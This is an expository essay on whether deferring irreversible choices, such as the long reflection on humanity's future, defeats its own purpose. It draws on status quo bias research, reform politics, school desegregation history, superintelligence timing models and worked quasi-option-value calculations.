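# When postponing a decision closes off options

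## The proposal to wait and the objection that waiting is a choice

Several philosophers have proposed that humanity postpone its largest irreversible decisions, such as sending settlers or machines to other stars or adopting a permanent constitution for the whole world, until it understands much better what is worth aiming at. The best-known version of the proposal is the *long reflection*, a period of centuries or far longer in which people avoid irreversible steps and work out what is of value. Supporters argue that people who have not yet decided can still decide either way. The standard objection is that waiting is also a choice, and that the options may be gone before anyone is wise enough to choose between them. In the meantime, risks build up, rivals act, resources move out of reach, and the people who benefit from present arrangements continue to benefit.

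### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. In Ord's strategy, humanity first reaches *existential security*, then holds the long reflection, then sets about achieving its potential. The post *What is existential security*, which is mostly excerpts from the book, gives his definition of existential security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low".

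William MacAskill, a philosopher who has promoted the idea alongside Ord, described the same sequence in two 2018 interviews, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). He wants humanity first to cut the risk of extinction almost to zero, and then pictures perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, are more guarded. They define the long reflection as a period of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in which civilisation devotes itself to working out what ultimately matters, and ask whether humanity is ever likely to be in a situation that warrants one and how anyone would implement it. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, closed in July 2025 without settling either question.

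The reason for waiting is the record of moral error. MacAskill points out that Aristotle was clever and morally serious but still thought slavery justified because some people's good lives depended on it. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in support of Ord's proposal, applies this record to space. If people had reached the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they might have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. The leading moral theories still disagree about which futures are good at all. Totalism ranks populations by their total welfare, so it can favour enormous numbers of barely happy minds. A critical-level view counts only welfare above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall below it, so it could rank the same population as worse than an empty universe. Settling a galaxy according to the wrong theory would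 be a very large mistake. The case for waiting doesn't depend on objective moral truths. *For A Deep Reflection* notes that someone can doubt that beauty is objective and still think carefully before trying to make something beautiful.

All this assumes that people who think for longer will, on the whole, think better. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on these questions for years, is less confident that time alone will help. Dai argues that people are overconfident about their own philosophy, easy to manipulate, and motivated by status in ways they seldom discuss. Correcting those faults would take a long time and might fail. In the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord accepted most of this as an account of what a long reflection would have to achieve. Ord was hopeful because of the moral progress of the last three thousand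 years, much of which came from a few scattered people in difficult circumstances.

*Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference wiki, lists proposed lengths of centuries or more (Ord), tens of thousands of years (the institute's agenda), thousands or millions of years (Dai, in 2019) and perhaps a million years (MacAskill). Ord offered his figure as a guess, and MacAskill based his on how much time humanity can spare. None of the figures comes from an estimate of how long moral questions take to settle. The Earth has half a billion to a billion years left, on MacAskill's figures, and the stars will burn for a hundred trillion. A million years is a tenth of one per cent of a billion, equivalent to about a month in a life of eighty years, and ten thousand years would be equivalent to about seven hours. In comments from 2026, Ord put the ideal at thousands of years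 and the upper limit at millions, beyond which delay would start to lose an appreciable share of the future. At the other extreme, *For A Deep Reflection* says that AI might eventually get through more reflection in a few years than unaided humans would in a thousand.

The proposal is narrower than its name suggests. Ord would delay radical technologies and choices, and his examples are artificial superintelligence and a diaspora of humanity through the galaxy. In the passages of *The Precipice* that MichaelA quotes, Ord expects life and progress in most areas to carry on, and compares the period to the Renaissance. People would not have to finish the reflection before doing anything, but they would need to be confident in the broad shape of what they were aiming at before each bold and potentially irreversible step. Ord complained in 2026 that some critics attack a ban on all new technology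 until the reflection ends, which neither he nor MacAskill has proposed.

Proponents of the long reflection differ somewhat on how it relates to superintelligence. Ord places it before anyone builds superintelligence and believes MacAskill meant the same, though MacAskill's 2018 sketch already had artificial agents doing moral philosophy while people kept the final judgement. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill treats the long reflection as one form of "viatopia", an intermediate state from which a society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, and presents viatopia as the goal for the transition to superintelligence. The difference affects what people would be postponing and how long they could postpone it, since a choice about a machine that several companies are racing to build may be lost much sooner than a choice about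 distant galaxies.

### A buyer waiting for a survey

A house purchase has the same structure. A buyer likes a house and has ordered a survey to learn whether the roof is sound. Meanwhile, other bidders are viewing the house. Her waiting is a *deferral*, meaning that she leaves the decision unmade for now but intends to make it later. The wait gives her *option value*, the value of still being able to choose once she knows more. If the surveyor finds rot, she can walk away, which she could not do if she had already signed.

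Signing would be *irreversible*, meaning that nobody could undo it, or only at a cost that would deter almost anyone. Losing the house to another bidder would also be irreversible for her, which is easy to forget. The *window* is the period before buying becomes impossible or much more expensive. The *default path* is what happens while she waits, and who decides it. Here the seller keeps showing the house and will sell to anyone who offers enough by Friday.

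Suppose instead that the seller has agreed in writing to take the house off the market for three weeks. The buyer can now wait just as long as before with almost no risk of losing the house. Waiting might have been foolish before, but it is prudent now, only because what happens by default while she waits has changed.

### The objection as an argument

With these terms in place, the objection to postponing humanity's largest decisions runs as follows.

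1. People defer a decision so that a later and wiser decider can choose among the options open now.
2. The later decider can choose an option only if that option survives the wait.
3. During the wait events continue along the default path, and some of them remove options for good.
4. For at least some of humanity's largest decisions, the events likely to occur during the wait would remove the very options that people were waiting to choose between.
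5. So, for those decisions, deferral defeats its own purpose.

The first two premises are close to truisms, and it is hard to deny that events remove options. A catastrophe can kill everyone who might have chosen. Physical processes continue while people deliberate, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. A rival can also act alone while everyone else debates. One reader of MichaelA's collection asked how anybody would prevent this without a totalitarian world government, and MichaelA replied that he did not think anyone had a detailed answer.

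Provisional arrangements can also become hard to change. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue that values, institutions and distributions of power can become locked in, and that this shapes the long-run future apart from extinction. Bargaining power shifts too. MacAskill once suggested dividing the universe equally among ten billion people, who could then trade their shares. People might agree to that while they are roughly equal, but anyone who had become far more powerful than the rest would have little reason to.

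Greaves and colleagues raise a case that is harder to classify. A planner who leaves an irreversible decision to better-informed successors may find that they want different things, so the option survives but will be used for other ends. Whether this counts as a loss depends on why their values changed. If the successors' values changed because they understood more, the delay has served its purpose. If propaganda or drift changed them, the result is a loss by the planner's standards. The planner may be unable to tell in advance which will happen.

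The serious disagreement is over the fourth premise, that the likely events would remove the options that matter. In a 2018 article excerpted by MichaelA, Lukas Gloor argued that people rely too heavily on the choices their descendants will have. Gloor was disputing the claim that preventing extinction is a top priority even for people who suspect that suffering matters most, because descendants who reach that conclusion can decline to colonise space. Gloor replied that this reassurance holds in futures controlled by careful and modest altruists, but those futures have already avoided most of the bad outcomes. The worrying futures are those that pass a point of no return without such people in charge. Gloor still gives option value some weight, but an option should not be valued as if the ideal decision-maker were certain to be there to use it.

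Defenders of the long reflection can reply that existential risk, as they define it, includes anything that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. A society that had really reached existential security would be safe from a rival who seized the whole future, as well as from asteroids and plagues, so most of the options that matter would survive the wait more or less by definition. This reply is correct but doesn't help much, because most postponements that anyone will propose start well short of existential security, and getting there may itself require large irreversible decisions, as critics such as Robin Hanson and Felix Stocker have argued.

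Dai doubts that security can come first. He argues that an uncorrected humanity can derail its own reflection, or end it early out of overconfidence, so humanity will not be secure until it has mostly corrected itself. Ord still thinks his ordering is roughly right and expects these traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, but he grants that separating security from reflection so cleanly is a simplification. If so, some reflection will take place while the risks remain, and during that time the objection that waiting is a choice cannot be answered by defining reflection as something that starts after security.

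### What "waiting is a choice" can mean

People who say that waiting is a choice may be making any of three claims, and they often slide from one to another.

They may mean that we lose something by waiting. The buyer pays another month's rent, and a civilisation that stays at home forgoes whatever good it could have done elsewhere. MacAskill's arithmetic about a million years addresses this claim, and if the arithmetic is right, the loss is small as a share of the whole. Even a large loss would not show that waiting is a mistake, since what the buyer learns from the survey may be worth much more than the rent.

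They may mean that waiting favours some outcomes over others. Suppose the buyer's husband would rather not move. Every week without a decision is a week in the old flat, so delay gives him what he wants without his having to win the argument. The house may still be for sale afterwards, but the delay was not neutral between the couple. The same goes for any postponement that leaves today's owners and governments in place. This is a fair complaint against anyone who presents waiting as taking no side. By itself, though, it does little to settle whether to wait, because deciding today also favours someone, very likely whoever is strongest today.

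Or they may mean that waiting can destroy the choice it was meant to protect. A buyer who waits for a survey due on Saturday loses the house if another bidder signs on Friday. Only this claim makes deferral self-defeating, and it doesn't follow from the other two. A buyer who waits two years may pay a lot in rent, but she can still buy the house if the seller is bound by contract to wait. A delay of one afternoon adds almost no rent, yet it can lose her the house. Critics therefore can't establish that a long reflection would be self-defeating just by showing that it would cause large losses or suit the powerful, and defenders can't establish that the options would still be there at the end just by showing that a million years is a tiny share of the future.

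It is not always clear whether waiting has made an option more expensive or removed it. If the seller raises the price by two per cent, the buyer can still choose to buy for slightly more, but if the seller doubles it, she has effectively lost the option. Ord observes that some options are worth closing because they would close so many others, such as the option of deliberately causing human extinction. Waiting has to preserve the particular options that gave people a reason to wait.

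Anyone judging a postponement can break the objection into a series of checks. They can start with what happens if nobody decides, and who gains from it. They can then compare what they might learn by waiting with the chance of losing the option, and add up the risk of catastrophe and the cosmic resources lost through delay. They can also check whether provisional arrangements will become permanent, whether rivals will act first, whether whoever holds something in the meantime will end up owning it, and whether some agreements are possible only before anyone knows the outcome. They can test the resulting judgement against historical postponements, then sort decisions by whether anyone can undo the delay and design a postponement that keeps options open.

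## Describe what happens if nobody decides, and who gains from it

People who propose postponing a decision usually describe the later choice with some care but hardly describe what happens in the meantime. They can fix this by writing down what happens if nobody decides as an option like any other, including who gains and who loses from it.

Suppose two sisters inherit their mother's house in equal shares. The younger already lives there and pays no rent, though a similar house nearby would rent for £1,000 a month. They cannot agree whether to sell, so they put off the decision for two years. Whether the delay costs either of them anything depends on the alternative they compare it with.

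### Choosing a baseline

If the sisters measure losses against the present arrangement, nobody loses, because the younger has free housing throughout. If they measure against equal shares, each is entitled to half of the housing's £1,000 monthly value, so the delay moves £500 a month from the elder to the younger, or £12,000 over two years. They could also measure against what they would have agreed at the start. The elder might have accepted £300 a month, since the younger mends the roof and keeps the pipes from freezing, and in that case the delay costs the elder £7,200.

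Present arrangements are useful as a starting point because everyone can observe them and people have made plans around them. The younger sister, for example, may have turned down a flat elsewhere. Where each party can refuse a deal, bargaining starts from present arrangements even if they are unfair. Equal shares make most sense for things that nobody made and nobody yet holds, which includes most of the universe, but somebody still has to decide who gets a share. Dividing equally among countries is very different from dividing equally among living people. Unlike equal shares, a hypothetical agreement can take account of work and need, but nobody signed it, and each sister will tend to reconstruct the agreement that suits her.

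People use a *status quo baseline* when they count gains and losses from present arrangements as if those arrangements needed no justification. The best-known critic of this practice is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), he attacks "status quo neutrality", the idea that a government takes sides only when it changes what people now have. Sunstein replies that what people now have is already the result of government action. A landowner, for example, can keep others off a field because the police and the courts will remove them. Sunstein writes that governmental rules "constitute" the distribution of wealth and entitlements (quoted in a critical essay in the Claremont Review of Books). A government that declines to change the distribution is still enforcing it, and people can ask for its reasons.

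Sunstein's main historical example is *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Sunstein argues that the judges treated the bargains employers and bakers made under the common law as natural, so only departures from them looked partisan. David Bernstein challenges this history in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, including the claim that the judges were protecting the existing distribution of wealth. In *Reply Lochnering* (2003), Sunstein conceded that his original article was not a work of legal history, but he still saw a close connection between the Court's narrow view of government power and its use of common-law baselines. The point about baselines holds whoever is right about the history, because it does not depend on what judges believed in 1905.

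Present arrangements need to be justified, though there may be a good justification for them. Someone assessing a postponement can work out who gains and who loses against two or three baselines without settling which one is correct. If a delay looks harmless only against the status quo baseline, it is probably harming somebody.

### The pull of whatever exists

It is hard to describe fairly what happens if nobody decides, because people like an option better once it is the existing one. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reports how 486 students answered a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. One question asked them to invest an inheritance from a great-uncle in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Each student read only one version of the question. In the neutral version, the uncle had left a sum of money.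 In the others, he had already invested much of it in one of the four options, and switching would cost next to nothing. In the groups offered all four choices, 32 per cent of students chose municipal bonds in the neutral version, 47 per cent when the uncle had already bought them, and 21 per cent when he had bought something else.

The groups were small, and some items showed no effect. The difference was statistically significant at the lenient 10 per cent level in only 31 of 54 comparisons. From the pooled answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that two options that would split the vote evenly on neutral terms would split it 59 to 41 if one were the status quo, in its favour. In their equation, being the status quo helps unpopular options most. It adds about 15 percentage points to an option that a tenth of people would choose on neutral terms, and about 3 to one that four-fifths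 would choose.

One item resembles a real public decision. Students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and nearby farms, and they read how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. When that figure was 100,000 acre-feet, the students gave the town 153,000 on average, and when it was 300,000, they gave the town 200,000. Everything else they knew about the town and the farms was the same.

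Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real choices. In 1986 about 31 per cent of Harvard's longer-standing employees belonged to the old Blue Cross health plan, but only 10 per cent of that year's newcomers chose it. Longer-standing employees were more likely than newcomers to belong to it in every age group. Loyalty to a family doctor may explain part of this, since many members moved to a cheaper plan from the same insurer that let them keep their doctor. The results were also weaker when students had made the earlier choice themselves. In two of four versions of an aircraft-leasing exercise, the first year's decision had no significant effect on the second year's.

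The main finding has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original scenarios in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 American participants. They found the bias in decisions about a budget, an investment and a job, but not in one about the colour of a car.

*Omission bias*, a preference for harm that results from doing nothing over a smaller harm that results from acting, also favors waiting. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would kill some children. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept the vaccine at any risk of death below 10 in 10,000. Many people set a much lower limit, which averaged about 5 in 10,000. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued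 in 2003 that the way of asking had exaggerated the effect. Omission bias and status quo bias normally both favor postponement. Ritov and Baron later suggested that some apparent status quo bias is really omission bias, since keeping things as they are usually requires no action, though Xiao and colleagues cite some evidence that the two operate independently.

### Reversing the question

People find it hard to tell whether they prefer the existing state for good reasons. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper on the medical enhancement of intelligence, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a check. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would have bad consequences overall should consider whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they think it would, they believe the present value is better than anything nearby. Few values have that property, so they owe an explanation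 of why the present one does. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect bias.

The same five countries have held vetoes in the United Nations Security Council since 1945, though members have argued for decades about changing this. Suppose a diplomat thinks that giving vetoes to five more countries would make the world worse. To check her view for status quo bias, we can ask whether taking vetoes away from two of the present five would make the world better. If she says yes, because every veto makes paralysis more likely, she shows no sign of the bias. If she says no, she must think that five is about the best number, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the victors of the Second World War had chosen it.

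She might still reasonably reply that five is nothing special but that the process of changing it would do more harm than any other number would do good. Bostrom and Ord accept arguments from transition costs in principle. The metric system, for example, is better than American measures, but it is unclear whether the United States should pay to switch. They also accept an argument from risk if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains.

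Bostrom and Ord add the *double reversal test* to catch people who overstate such costs. In their example, a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, but a safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Almost everyone would want the therapy. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and people will gradually become cleverer than they have ever been. Nobody would poison the water to prevent this, even though schools and tax codes would have to adjust much as they would if doctors had enhanced everyone in the first place. If avoiding these costs doesn't justify poisoning the water, it is a poor reason for refusing enhancement.

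Transition costs may explain some of the evidence for status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord report a survey of Californian electricity customers who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60 per cent preferred what they had, as did 58 per cent of those with cheaper, less reliable service. About 6 per cent of each group preferred the service the other group received. Although this looks like bias, each group could be right to stay put, because a household used to power cuts may have bought a gas stove and a household that never has them may have filled a freezer.

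Defenders of the status quo can also appeal to inherited wisdom. An arrangement that has lasted may work for reasons that nobody can fully state, and Xiao and colleagues list past success among the rational grounds for keeping an option. Bostrom and Ord discuss a biological version of this argument, which says that evolution has probably got the ratio of heart size to body size about right. They answer that this holds only where conditions have stayed the same and where evolution selected for what people now want. A taste for sugar, for example, was more useful when food was scarce. Similar limits apply to institutions. A parliament's customs have survived many crises, so they deserve some deference. But nobody has tried a rule for dividing a galaxy, so the current lack of one doesn't reflect any inherited wisdom.

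The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing because it exists, even when they could replace it with something slightly better. That may well be true of a cathedral, but it is less plausible as a reason for leaving a decision unmade.

### How a majority can vote against its own gain

Delay can win even among voters who have no bias at all. A hundred people vote on a reform by simple majority. Forty-nine of them know that they will gain 5 each. The other 51 know only that two of their number will gain 5 as well and that 49 will lose 1. Each of the 51 therefore expects

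(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) ÷ 51 ≈ −0.76.

They vote no, and the reform fails by 51 to 49. If it had passed, 51 people would have gained a total of 255, and the other 49 would have lost a total of 49.

The economists Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* that voters who are rational, look ahead and do not mind risk can reject a reform that would benefit most of them. In their example, the reform would benefit 60 per cent of people. 40 per cent already work in the industry that will gain, and know they will benefit. The rest work in another industry, where a third will gain 0.2 by changing jobs and two-thirds will lose 0.2. Since nobody there knows who will be able to change, each expects to lose about 0.067, and 60 per cent of voters reject the reform.

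If voters pass a reform that turns out to hurt most of them, they find this out and can repeal it, but if they reject a reform, nobody discovers who the extra winners would have been. The 51 face the same odds a year later and vote the same way, so postponing the decision doesn't help them make a better one.

Fernandez and Rodrik note that a promise to compensate the losers may not be credible. If the 51 eventual winners paid 1 to each of the 49 losers, it would cost each winner about 0.96 and leave everyone at least as well off as before. But once the reform is in place, the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying. As evidence for their account, Fernandez and Rodrik cite trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, which authoritarian governments imposed against the wishes of business and which business later defended. These cases fit the model, but they are a few prominent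 reforms that lasted, and other explanations would fit them too.

Uncertainty can also favour reform. Ciccone (2001), in a reply also titled *Resistance to Reform*, points out that people may vote for a reform because each hopes to be among a few big winners. If 40 people in 100 will gain 5 and 60 will lose 1, and nobody knows who is who, everyone expects to gain 1.4 and votes yes. Some of the losers may then move into the work that the reform favours and vote to keep it. Ciccone also shows that, in a simple version of the model where every voter faces the same odds, uncertainty blocks only policies that would lower total income. In the hundred-person example with 49 known winners, the problem arises because the other 51 do not count those winners' large gains when they work out what they can expect for themselves.

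In two more recent models, suspicion can keep the old arrangement in place even if nobody thinks it is better. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), a proposer picks which policy to put forward, and a responder may reject one that would probably help both of them, suspecting that the proposer picked it for selfish reasons. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) describes a model of elections in which voters take other people's support for a policy as bad news for themselves.

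### Questions that never reach a vote

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power by limiting public debate to questions that do not threaten them, as well as by winning votes. They criticised studies that measured power by recording who won when a city council made a decision. Such studies miss grievances that people don't raise because doing so seems hopeless or dangerous. Bachrach and Baratz called this outcome a *nondecision*.

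Critics objected that nobody can observe something that did not happen. Matthew Crenson found a partial answer in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, where several companies operated, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on US Steel, did not pass one until 1962, so its residents lived with unregulated pollution for thirteen more years. Crenson found little sign that the company had campaigned against a law. Its reputation was enough to discourage people from pressing for one. Two towns are not much evidence, and they differed in other ways.

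For this reason a postponement can turn into a nondecision if no named person is responsible for reopening the question. The rule for ending a postponement also matters. Under a two-thirds rule, the reform put to the hundred voters above would have failed even if everyone had known the outcome in advance, because only 51 people stood to gain. Amending the US Constitution requires the agreement of three-quarters of the states, so any thirteen can block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest contain between 4 and 5 per cent of the population. Amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five countries that hold a veto, so any of them can block an amendment that would take its veto away.

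Requiring unanimity is stricter still. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026) models people who care about one another's gains and losses. If some of them are enemies, one may block a reform that would benefit everyone in order to deny the others their gains. The reform may still pass under majority voting.

There is a good case for requiring more than a bare majority when a decision cannot be undone, since a bare majority may be mistaken or short-lived. But such rules protect whoever the existing arrangement favours, which may be a vulnerable minority or one that is exploiting everyone else.

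### Fifteen years of deliberate speed

American school desegregation provides unusually clear figures on who is harmed by a delay. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. A year later it considered when the schools had to desegregate. Lawyers for the Black families asked for a deadline no later than September 1956. The Court set no date and sent the cases back to local federal judges, who were to take account of practical difficulties and admit the children "with all deliberate speed".

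The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg collected the results in *The Hollow Hope* (1991). His figures show the share of Black pupils in eleven southern states who went to school with any white pupils.

| School year | Share of Black pupils |
|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001% |
| 1960–61 | 0.16% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
| 1964–65 | 2.3% |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% |
| 1970–71 | 85.9% |

A Black child who started school in 1955 and stayed for twelve years would have left in 1967, when about five in six Black pupils in these states still had no white schoolmates. That child could not get those years back. White officials who wanted to keep segregation mostly succeeded without winning the legal argument. Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools from 1959 to 1964. White children went to a private academy, and most Black children had no regular schooling.

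The same ruling had different results where officials were less determined to resist. In the border states and Washington, DC, more than half of Black pupils attended school with white pupils by 1963–64. In the South, that share began to rise quickly only after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which allowed the federal government to withhold money from segregated schools. Southern senators had delayed that act too, holding up the bill for about sixty working days because ending a Senate debate required two-thirds of those voting. In 1969 the Court said that the time for "all deliberate speed" was over.

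A firm deadline in 1955 would have made each further year of segregation a breach of a court order. Without one, a school district could do nothing and say it was complying. Even a deadline might not have desegregated the South by 1956, because the Supreme Court had no troops. In 1957, President Eisenhower had to send soldiers to get nine Black students into one school in Little Rock.

Martin Luther King answered the advice to be patient in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), written to white clergymen who had called the protests there untimely. "This 'Wait' has almost always meant 'Never'", he wrote. King also rejected the idea that time cures injustice by itself. He thought time was neutral, and that people of ill will had used it more effectively than people of good will. His claim is about what happens by default in a particular situation and who is in charge of it, and anyone proposing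 a delay can check whether it holds in their own case.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The people who lose from a delay are sometimes less obvious. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models the best time to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He counts only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that a successful launch would bring cures for disease and ageing while a failed one would kill everyone. He weighs that risk against the deaths that would occur during a delay. The models imply that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

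Whether someone should want a launch delayed can depend on their age. Suppose that a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that ten years of safety work would reduce this to 5 per cent. A woman of 85 with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year has about a 35 per cent chance of living through the delay. Her chance of surviving both the delay and the launch is about 33 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if the launch happens today. For a man of 25 with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the delay raises the chance of survival from 80 to 94 per cent.

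Bostrom argues that the poor lose less if a launch goes wrong and gain more if it goes well. They also tend to have fewer years left, even though poor countries have younger populations. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off therefore has a reason to favour an earlier date than someone who counts everyone equally. The conclusion changes for anyone who thinks that a person of seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years, because that view gives more weight to the young, who still have most of their normal span to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because successful treatment would remove the reasons old age looks unattractive today. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

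The argument that the poor gain from an early launch is weaker than the argument that the old do. Poor people gain only if the benefits reach them, and Bostrom leaves aside most questions about who would receive those benefits. People's interests also don't settle what they want, since an old woman may care more about her grandchildren than about herself. Someone who also counts future generations may still favour a long delay on balance, but should say openly that the 85-year-old would lose by it.

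### Entering the wait as zero

People most often get this check wrong by listing the harms and benefits of acting while assuming that waiting has none. Bostrom objects to this in the debate over AI, where people often compare a dangerous launch with an imaginary state of safety. About 170,000 people already die every day, or 62 million a year.

The opposite mistake is to blame the delay for everything bad that happens during it. A launch this year would not prevent all 62 million deaths, and it might cause many more. We should compare the delay with what would really have happened if people had decided earlier. For the southern schools, that would have been a court order with a deadline, which many officials would have resisted.

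A zero also implies that nothing will change in the meantime. After two years, the sisters' house needs a new boiler, prices in the street have changed, and the younger sister has come to think of the house as hers. Even an accurate zero can mislead, because one person's gain can cancel out another's loss in the total. Compared with equal shares, the younger sister is £12,000 better off and the elder £12,000 worse off, so someone who adds up the effects on the family will correctly report that the delay cost nothing overall.

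## Compare the value of learning with the chance of losing the option

A delay that harms somebody may still be worthwhile if people learn enough during it. In the 1970s, economists worked out what such learning is worth, mainly for decisions about damming rivers and clearing wild land. They argued that waiting is right more often than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would suggest. But they assumed in their basic model that the option would still be there after the wait, and the case for waiting weakens quickly if it might not be.

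Suppose a town can build a dam across a valley. If the rock underneath is sound, the dam will bring a net gain of £100 million. If the rock leaks, the town will lose £60 million, and it will get back neither the money nor the valley. The two are equally likely, so the expected value of building now (the average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is, in millions,

½ × 100 − ½ × 60 = 20.

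In an ordinary cost-benefit test, the town compares this with the zero it would get from never building, and the dam passes. Now suppose that geologists can find out about the rock first. If it is sound, the town builds and gains 100. If it leaks, the town leaves the valley alone and gains nothing. Before the geologists report, waiting is worth

½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50.

So the town should wait, even though building today would be better than never building. Pindyck (2001) points out in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* that the alternatives to adopting a policy today include adopting it next year as well as never adopting it.

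### Quasi-option value

The extra 30 the town gets by waiting is the *quasi-option value* of leaving the valley alone for now. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, and Michael Hanemann later analysed the concept in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989).

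Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the model for a planner who can develop a tract of wild land in either of two periods. Developed land cannot be restored. The planner knows the benefits of development in the first period but not in the second, and wants the highest expected benefit overall. Benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of the land or none of it. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the planner learns as much about the future by leaving the land alone as by developing it, and they call this assumption very important.

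Write B(0) for the second-period benefit of wild land, B(1) for that of developed land, and E for an expected value. A planner who leaves the land wild but expects to learn nothing must settle on whichever use is better on average, which is worth max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)]). A planner who will learn the truth can pick the better use in each case, which is worth E[max(B(0), B(1))]. The quasi-option value is the difference:

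E[max(B(0), B(1))] − max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)]).

For the dam, the value of learning is 50 − 20 = 30. This value can never be negative, because someone who learns the truth can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the town is maximising its average payoff.

In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann describe the quantity as a shadow tax on acting now, a charge that a planner should add to the cost of acting if the calculation leaves out the chance to learn. If the dam would earn £10 million from electricity before the geologists finished, building now would be worth £30 million, still less than the £50 million from waiting. If the early income exceeded £30 million, the town should build at once and accept the risk. Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility reduces an act's net benefits, not that irreversible acts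 are always wrong. A planner who has already included the chance to learn, as in the £50 million above, would count it twice by adding the £30 million charge.

The corn example in *Option Value* shows that the tax can matter even when development looks far better. Botanists had found a wild relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, that might allow breeders to produce a perennial crop. Using partly hypothetical figures, *Option Value* puts the expected future benefits at $3.1 billion for developing the land and $0.76 billion for preserving it. The quasi-option value was still $328 million, so a planner should develop at once only if the immediate gain exceeded that amount.

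The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a handful of the few real estimates of the value of learning. Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa and found that the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay for the improvement. These results differ too much to support a rule of thumb about how large the value usually is.

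### When the option may disappear

Suppose that another town, upstream, may dam the river while the geologists are at work, which would make the site useless. Call the chance of this q, and assume that it is the same whether or not the rock is sound. The first town now gets its 50 only if the site survives, so waiting is better than building now when

50 × (1 − q) > 20, or q < 0.6.

The town should accept up to a 60 per cent chance of losing the site, which is probably more than most councils would expect.

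But the upstream dam might also take water that the town's farms already use, costing it £40 million. Then waiting wins only if

50 × (1 − q) − 40 × q > 20.

The left side simplifies to 50 − 90q, so q must be below one third.

Geologists also make mistakes. Suppose their report is right three times in four, whatever the rock is like. After a favourable report, building is worth ¾ × 100 − ¼ × 60 = 60. After an unfavourable one it is worth ¼ × 100 − ¾ × 60 = −20, so the town does not build. Each report is equally likely, so waiting is worth ½ × 60 = 30 if the site survives. With the farms' water still at risk, the town should wait only if

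30 × (1 − q) − 40 × q > 20.

This time the left side is 30 − 70q, so q must be below one seventh. The tolerable risk has fallen from 60 per cent to about 14 per cent, even though building now is worth 20 in every case.

The same calculation works for any deferral with this structure. If acting now is worth A, waiting is worth W provided the option survives, and losing the option costs L on top, waiting wins while

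q < (W − A) ÷ (W + L).

The numerator is what people gain by learning, and the denominator is what they give up if the option disappears. If a report is right less than 62.5 per cent of the time, the town would do better to build even after bad news, so the numerator is zero and waiting for the report isn't worth any risk of losing the site.

The larger the possible gain, the less risk of losing the option people should accept in order to learn more. If sound rock were worth £200 million instead of £100 million, building now would be worth £70 million and a perfect report would raise this to £100 million. The gain from learning would still be £30 million, since all of it comes from avoiding the £60 million loss in the bad case. Ben Bernanke, later the chair of the US Federal Reserve, called this the "bad news principle". But the town would lose twice as much if it lost the site, so even with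 no damage to the farms, it should wait only while q is below 30 per cent, compared with 60 per cent before.

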